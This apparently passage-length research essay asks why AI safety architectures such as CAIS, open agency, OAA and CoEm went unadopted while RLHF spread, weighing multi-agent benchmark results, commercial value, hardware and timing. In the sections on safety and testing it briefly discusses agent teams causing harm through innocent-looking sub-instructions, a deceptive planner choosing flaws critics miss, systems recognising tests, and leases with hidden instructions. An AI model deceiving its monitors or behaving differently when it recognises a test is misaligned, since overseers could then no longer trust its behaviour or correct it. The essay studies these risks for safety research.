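Kim, Gu and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested single agents and four team designs on six kinds of task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested 260 combinations in all, each with the same limit on total steps.

| Task | Single agent's average score | Relative change with a team, from worst design to best |
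|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Switching from a single agent to a team changed scores by −0.3% on average, but the effect varied widely by task. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effects on the business. A coordinator then combined their findings, raising the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft, a single agent that had to make a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made it. A team unnecessarily split the recipe lookup and an inventory check between two agents and used up its budget on messages.

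Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to perform worse than a single agent when the single agent already scored above about 45%. This was their most robust finding, although the software and command-line tests had only 20 problems for each combination.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which communication between agents can help: the agents have different information, an outside check can separate good work from bad, or the agents are different models that make different mistakes. All three matter to the safety proposals.

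CAIS would deliberately limit what each component knows, so that components have different information. This makes communication useful, but the agents then have to combine what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested how well five copies of a small open model could do this when choosing among four candidates. Every copy saw the facts that favoured a wrong candidate, but only two of the six that favoured the right one. After discussion they chose correctly 18% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. One copy that saw all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. Larger models may well do better, but the result suggests that limiting components' knowledge for safety could greatly reduce performance.

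The evidence for outside checks is more encouraging. *WybeCoder* (2026) uses language models to write code together with a proof that the code is correct. A team version splits each problem into smaller goals. With GPT-5, giving one team more computing was better than starting a second team from scratch, up to about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked in sequence, that limit was about 22 calls. This supports the part of OAA in which AI searches and a program checks, at least for software.

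Drexler wanted a variety of models because that would make collusion harder. In a small trial on web research, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the strong model. Mixed teams without a coordinator gained 2 points, mostly because of their strongest member. Variety might still be worth having for safety, but on this evidence performance alone does not justify it.

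### Safety in teams

Most of these studies measured only performance. Tran and Kiela state that safety constraints were outside their scope. The studies that also measured safety do not support the idea that dividing a system into parts makes it safer by default.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer for a user whose request is harmless in itself but leads to harm in the circumstances. Models with safety training consistently caused harm more often in a team than alone, even when the same model did both the planning and the operating. One likely reason is that the operator receives small instructions that look innocent out of context. This resembles Wei Dai's objection to bounded services.

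Agreement among agents can also mislead. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of the small model debate exam questions, all five settled on the same wrong answer to 16.4% of them, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. A manager who approves a plan because every critic agrees with it would therefore be safer if the critics had not discussed it with one another.

Kim and colleagues did find a benefit from central checking. They estimated that, relative to a single agent, coordination failures magnified errors by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked without checks and 4.4 when a coordinator reviewed their work. These factors measure extra work in the agents' records, not failed tasks, which rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Even 4.4 is above the single-agent level, so the checking mostly limited a problem that dividing the work had created.

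However, researchers and companies built these teams to perform well, without most of the limits that the safety proposals call for. The agents generally have broad skills, their plans don't have to be understandable to a person, and their critics don't have to be independent of their planners. A team with those limits might be much safer than the ones in these studies, but also slower and more expensive.

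### What testers could not have measured in 2023

Some parts of each proposal were ready for a test in 2023, and others depended on abilities or components that did not exist.

| Proposal | Testable in 2023 | Not testable in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Narrow components against one general model; alarms for suspicious requests | Whether services can together do everything a general intelligence could |
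| Drexler's open agency | Planners, critics and auditors working on plans with planted flaws | Whether people can follow plans from planners far more capable than they are |
| OAA | A proof checker that approves or rejects policies in a small invented world | A world model and a list of limits good enough for real decisions |
| CoEm | A readable process for a job like lease review; whether supervisors catch its mistakes | Emulation of an expert's intuition; a dependable ceiling at human ability |

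Drexler's open agency fares best in this comparison and OAA fares worst. A proof checker in a toy world would have shown that OAA's parts fit together, but nearly all the doubt about OAA is about whether anyone can describe the real world well enough, a problem that a toy world avoids by design.

If teams help most on tasks that a single model usually fails, a test in 2023 might have favoured the architectures more than one in 2026, because single models failed more tasks then. A real advantage for open agency on GPT-4 could therefore have faded within a couple of years. This is one reason to repeat the test at several scales, although testers in 2023 could not have included models as capable as later ones.

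Rare disasters are the hardest thing to measure, for single models as much as for systems of parts. By the same arithmetic as for CoEm's "perfect accuracy", testers need about three million jobs without a disaster to be 95% confident that a system causes one in fewer than one in a million jobs. They would also have to recreate the conditions in which a disaster might happen, convincingly enough that the system does not recognise the test.

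OAA would use proof instead of counting, but the other proposals would have to rely on substitutes, such as harmless versions of the failures people worry about. If an open agency's critics found 95 of 100 planted flaws, that would be good evidence that they are useful. It would be weaker evidence that they could catch a planner trying to deceive them, since such a planner would choose flaws that critics tend to miss.

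## Other explanations for why the proposals were not adopted

Besides its test results, RLHF differed from the three architecture proposals in three ways that could each explain its wider adoption. It took few resources to add to an existing model, it improved a product, and its developers worked at the company that first used it.

### Ease of addition

A company could try RLHF on a model it already had and lose little if the results were poor. A company building a new architecture might not learn until late in the project whether the new parts worked together.

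A reader of Conjecture's CoEm announcement thought connecting to other work in the field mattered most for small organisations, which create value through "bolt-on components" that others can use. Conjecture's earlier interpretability research could be used this way. CoEm connected to nothing else in the field, so the reader expected it to have an effect only if Conjecture became extraordinarily successful. Another reader agreed but saw this as a point in CoEm's favour, because researchers tend to neglect projects that will achieve either very little or a great deal.

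If ease of addition is what counts, developers should favour easy ideas whether or not anyone has demonstrated them. The safety ideas examined so far sort like this:

| | Easy to add to an existing model | Needs a new model or a rebuilt system |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated on a language model | RLHF and Constitutional AI (adopted); process supervision (no clear adoption in training) | Softmax linear units, weight-sparse networks, Steerling-8B (none adopted) |
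| Not publicly demonstrated at the time | Leaving reasoning untrained (adopted); Scientist AI as a guardrail (not ready) | CAIS, open agency, CoEm (none adopted) |

Developers adopted three of the five easy ideas and none of the six hard ones. If ease made no difference, the chance that all three adopted ideas would be easy is 5/11 × 4/10 × 3/9, or about 6%. The evidence that demonstration mattered is much weaker. Six of the eleven ideas had been demonstrated, and developers adopted two of them. If demonstration made no difference, the chance that at least two of the three adopted ideas would be demonstrated ones is 58%.

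The sample is as small and unrepresentative as before, and the sorting is debatable. Softmax linear units require training a new model, but large developers do that regularly and could have included them in the next one. Moving them to the easy column raises the 6% to 12%.

Drexler's open agency is also easier to add than the table suggests, because teams like Anthropic's research agents use models the company already has. The difficulty of building teams therefore can't explain why companies didn't make the roles easy for people to follow. Similarly, a former Conjecture intern described CoEm as a matter of degree, in an account that people at the company commented on before it appeared. A system becomes more bounded each time its builders use a smaller model or move a step into a form that people can check.

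Companies will start again with a new architecture if they expect it to produce a much better model. In mid-2017 most language models were still LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. By 2019 OpenAI had built GPT-2 on the transformer, a new design from Google. Developers did, however, have less existing work to throw away then than they did in 2023.

### Commercial value

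Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) is the best account of what RLHF was worth to companies. Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, wrote it about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some people in AI safety thought his work had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano answered that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that training a model to imitate good replies worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as the commercial stakes grew.

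A critic in the replies found this baffling. As far as the critic could see, RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which by one bank's estimate had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. The critic guessed that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because OpenAI had made a chat assistant for ordinary users instead of a tool for programmers, anyone could try it, and most people had not noticed how good language models had become.

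Two of OpenAI's earlier models allow a rough test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and used RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One reader who had tested 002 in conversation found ChatGPT clearly better, and another thought ChatGPT was about level with 003. The models may also have differed in their underlying data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

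Participants later argued about Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. The critic called it "economically unviable", relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Someone else pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had trained it badly. Someone also suggested that RLHF prevents bad replies more than it improves good ones. That seems plausible and would reconcile the two sides, because a modest average improvement can still determine whether a company is willing to release a product.

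This dispute matters little for the architecture proposals, because RLHF probably did not take a place that CoEm or open agency would otherwise have filled. Christiano thought that if developers had not adopted RLHF, it would have been because "hackier alternatives" worked just as well. The obvious alternative, the training behind text-davinci-002, also used human ratings to train an existing language model. Nobody in the discussion suggested that companies without RLHF would have turned to a system of separate, inspectable parts.

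Commercial value explains RLHF's spread better than its origin. OpenAI's researchers started in 2017, when most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that learning from expensive human judgements was impractical. If profit had been the main cause throughout, the work should have started once profits were in sight, and companies with no interest in safety should have been among the first to do it. Christiano considered using simulated feedback to show that the amount needed was affordable, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. They chose the experiment partly because it would be persuasive, which is good evidence that demonstrations mattered at that stage. After the 2020 work on summaries made the method look ready for production, some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products.

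RLHF also spread as researchers who had worked on it changed employers. Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for fine-tuning language models, moved to DeepMind and co-wrote its 2022 paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained partly on human preferences. The critic told Christiano that RLHF teams at organisations without such links would be better evidence that its adoption was inevitable. Drexler, davidad and Conjecture had no comparable group of colleagues inside the leading developers. But softmax linear units were not adopted even though Anthropic's own researchers invented them.

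A company would have wanted to know who would buy a CoEm, which a benchmark score could not have shown. One reader of Conjecture's post listed what they considered the minimum normally needed to bring research to market: finding out what users want, planning how to reach them, teaching them where the product helps, selling it, helping them through the last steps of using it, and scaling everything up.

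### Momentum

The proposals may also have gone unadopted because they ran against a long trend in AI research. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, building in knowledge helps for a while, but progress levels off and methods that use more search or learning overtake it. He found this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

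The argument depends on how fast computing grows. Suppose a hand-built system misreads 10% of contracts and a learned system misreads 20%, but the learned system's error rate halves with every hundredfold increase in computing. If computing per dollar doubles every two years and budgets stay the same, the learned system takes about 13 years to catch up. If developers also spend more, so that the computing they use quadruples every year, it takes a little over three years. The faster rate is closer to how computing for language models has grown recently. A hand-built system could therefore lose its initial advantage before its designers finish building it.

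CoEm is the most vulnerable of the three to Sutton's argument. Sutton recalls that when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, researchers who had tried to capture human understanding complained that this "was not how people played chess". Conjecture's slogan described systems that are good at chess for the same reasons people are. OAA is a mixed case, since people have to understand its world model but machines do the searching. Drexler's open agency is the least vulnerable, because general models can fill every role, although people still decide what the roles are.

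The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had shifted to designing networks and preparing data. People design a vision network to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, because making it learn this from scratch would be very wasteful, and they also assemble and label the training data. Brooks wanted to count all the resources a method uses, including that human work. RLHF supports his argument, since it trains a model on human judgements from thousands of comparisons. But the human work Brooks describes improves a single learned system and leaves its reasoning as opaque as before, so his objection does little to defend CoEm.

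Sutton's essay is also an awkward explanation for the success of language models. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Richard Sutton* presents him as thinking they are a dead end, and the interviewer's summary of his case is that they cannot learn on the job. Hooker's later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* questions the faith in scale on different grounds. Llama-3 8B, for example, now outperforms Falcon 180B, which used about five times as much computing. It also outperforms BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters, but this is weaker evidence because Llama trained on enough text to use nearly twice as much computing as BLOOM, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. Even so, the small models that overtook the large ones were ordinary language models with better training, not systems of inspectable parts.

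An idea can also win because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its merits. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for such cases. Unsuitable hardware held back neural networks for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at large matrix multiplications. Then people found that graphics chips, designed for video games, were good at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

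Newer chips suit the dominant designs even better, which makes alternatives more expensive to try. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to help computers recognise objects from different angles. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard networks. Developing a new chip took two to three years and typically cost $30–80 million. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models that generate text by diffusion, which developers may neglect because the hardware is better suited to transformers.

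The hardware explanation fits some safety ideas well. Hooker noted that the chips of 2020 could not take advantage of networks with scattered zero weights, so hardware may account for part of the enormous amount of compute that weight-sparse models need. The explanation fits the architecture proposals less well. Open agency and CoEm mostly consist of ordinary code, which runs on any chip, and calls to language models, which run on the chips the industry buys. OAA is the proposal most likely to have been held back by hardware, since checking proofs and computing with sets of probability distributions involve different operations from training a network. But OAA lacked a definition of the world model, which better chips would not have provided.

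Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence what manufacturers build, for example by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available. To show that hardware held back OAA, somebody would have to find a part of it that works but runs too slowly on existing chips, and nobody had developed OAA far enough to do that.

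### Timing

One reader told Conjecture that it had started CoEm too late. In the reader's view, anyone who wanted to build a competitive general AI from scratch, or even come within five years of the best, had to begin much earlier. The reader would have liked CoEm much more if Conjecture had announced it seven years before, and thought the project would now need "huge miracles" to finish in time.

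In 2016, Drexler began circulating the documents that became CAIS, but no leading developer adopted it. If lateness were the main problem with the proposals of 2022 and 2023, CAIS should have done better than they did. The comparison is imperfect because Drexler offered a framework, not a system to build.

A proposal can also be tried too early. In mid-2017, Christiano and a colleague tried RLHF on an LSTM language model, but the results were not promising enough to pursue at a larger scale. RLHF was a sound idea, but the language models were too weak. CoEm would have had the same problem in 2016, when no language model could reliably label a contract clause.

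RLHF also needed more time than the architectures got. About four and a half years passed between the first paper in June 2017 and January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model. Christiano says the language work took about 2.5 times as long as he had scheduled. At the same pace as RLHF, CoEm would have reached customers as a default product in autumn 2027, a year and a half after Conjecture announced that it was winding down.

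A late start matters less to a company that copies the leaders. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, and it could use the published methods, software and chips that earlier developers had used. A company with a different architecture has to work out much more for itself. Conjecture's late start therefore probably hurt CoEm because its architecture was so different, and would have mattered much less if Conjecture had been building an addition to an existing model.

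### Purpose

Some of this work was meant to change how people think about AI. Drexler called CAIS mostly descriptive. Its main point is that people should stop picturing advanced AI as a single agent, and they can do that without building anything.

The former intern's account similarly treats CoEm's technical research as one part of a campaign against the assumption that AI must consist of ever larger black boxes. Most safety researchers try to keep the alignment tax low, because otherwise no company will use their ideas. Conjecture accepted a high tax because it assumed that governments would stop anyone from building a competitive but unsafe system. On that assumption, Conjecture had to persuade lawmakers, and indifference from OpenAI or Google was to be expected. One reader objected that a few companies would keep building black boxes even if everyone else stopped, a problem that international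 enforcement was supposed to solve.

If the proposals' purpose explains why they were not adopted, the people behind them should not have been trying very hard to get companies to use them. That was true of Drexler in 2019 but only partly true of Conjecture, which also told businesses that CoEm was what they wanted to buy. It was false of OAA's designers, who planned a prototype partly to win developers over. People who want to change minds may also still need a demonstration. According to the same account, Conjecture's short-term goal was to demonstrate that AI could be bounded at all.

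Christiano did not develop RLHF mainly as a product either. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties and possibly fail, and hoped that building one would get people working on the next problem. Companies adopted it for their own reasons. An inventor's purpose affects what gets built and tested, but has little effect on what others do with the result.

### Which way the causation runs

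The lack of a prototype may be why a proposal has no backers, or it may be a result of having none. It is also possible that neither causes the other, and that people build and adopt whatever looked promising to them from the start.

That last possibility can make demonstrations seem to increase adoption even when they don't. Suppose half of all safety ideas look useful to a company, and it adopts 50% of those and 5% of the rest, based only on its first impression. If researchers demonstrate 80% of the useful-looking ideas and 20% of the others, the company will adopt 41% of the demonstrated ideas and 14% of the undemonstrated ones. Someone who saw only those totals could conclude that a demonstration roughly tripled an idea's chances of adoption.

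OpenAI's backing seems to be part of the reason RLHF reached a working demonstration. OpenAI kept supporting the work after the LSTM prototype of 2017 failed, and the following year Irving started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure. An outside group with the same disappointing prototype might have found it very hard to raise money for a second attempt.

Lack of money is only a partly convincing explanation for why the architectures were not adopted. Conjecture had raised roughly $10 million before it announced CoEm, and ARIA funded OAA's successor without a prototype. A lack of funding can explain why Conjecture never trained the special language model it wanted, but not why nobody ran a test of Drexler's open agency small enough for a graduate student to pay for.

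Interest and incentives are more plausible explanations. The people drawn to these proposals mostly wrote about them, while skilled language model experimenters mostly worked on methods that a developer might use. Christiano warned of a similar problem, in which a safety community avoids engineering work and then struggles to implement its own ideas. A proposal with few experimenters gets no prototype, and the lack of a prototype then discourages other experimenters, so a small initial difference can become a large one without anybody deciding that the idea is bad.

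If developers changed their plans after an excellent result from a group they had no prior interest in, first impressions could not explain the change. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B may prove to be such a case.

### What a good demonstration in 2023 might have changed

Suppose a small team had run the lease-review test with GPT-4 in mid-2023, and the single model and the step-by-step process both gave the right advice on 80% of the leases. Suppose also that, of the 50 leases with hidden instructions, the single model approved 30 and the step-by-step process approved 5, but the process used four times as many tokens.

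OpenAI and Google would probably not have reorganised their products around this result, because they were competing to release better chatbots and the process gives no better advice to an ordinary customer with an honest lease. They might well have copied the easy additions, such as ordinary code that checks whether a quoted clause appears in the document. It would have been much easier to leave out the lawyer's veto and the readable rules, which make the process safe in other ways.

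Smaller companies that sell to banks, hospitals and law firms had more reason to be interested, because customers who are liable for mistakes may be willing to pay for four times as many tokens. Use by these companies would not count as adoption by leading developers, but it could have funded the next prototype.

A working demonstration would have given researchers a result to replicate and challenge. Even a poor result could have shown what to fix in open agency or CoEm, as one did for RLHF in 2019. A demonstration might also have drawn policymakers' attention. Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and a working example would have been easier to show ministers than a forum post. Because there were so many other obstacles to adoption, a demonstration would probably have had more effect on research and policy in its first year than on any leading company's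 products.

A team might also have tested an open agency on a model too weak for the agency's components to follow one another's work, and wrongly concluded that the design was bad. Christiano had expected methods based on debate and on dividing problems into parts to start working on Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Better single models would later have eroded any advantage, so the period in which a demonstration could have impressed a developer may have been quite short for any particular task.
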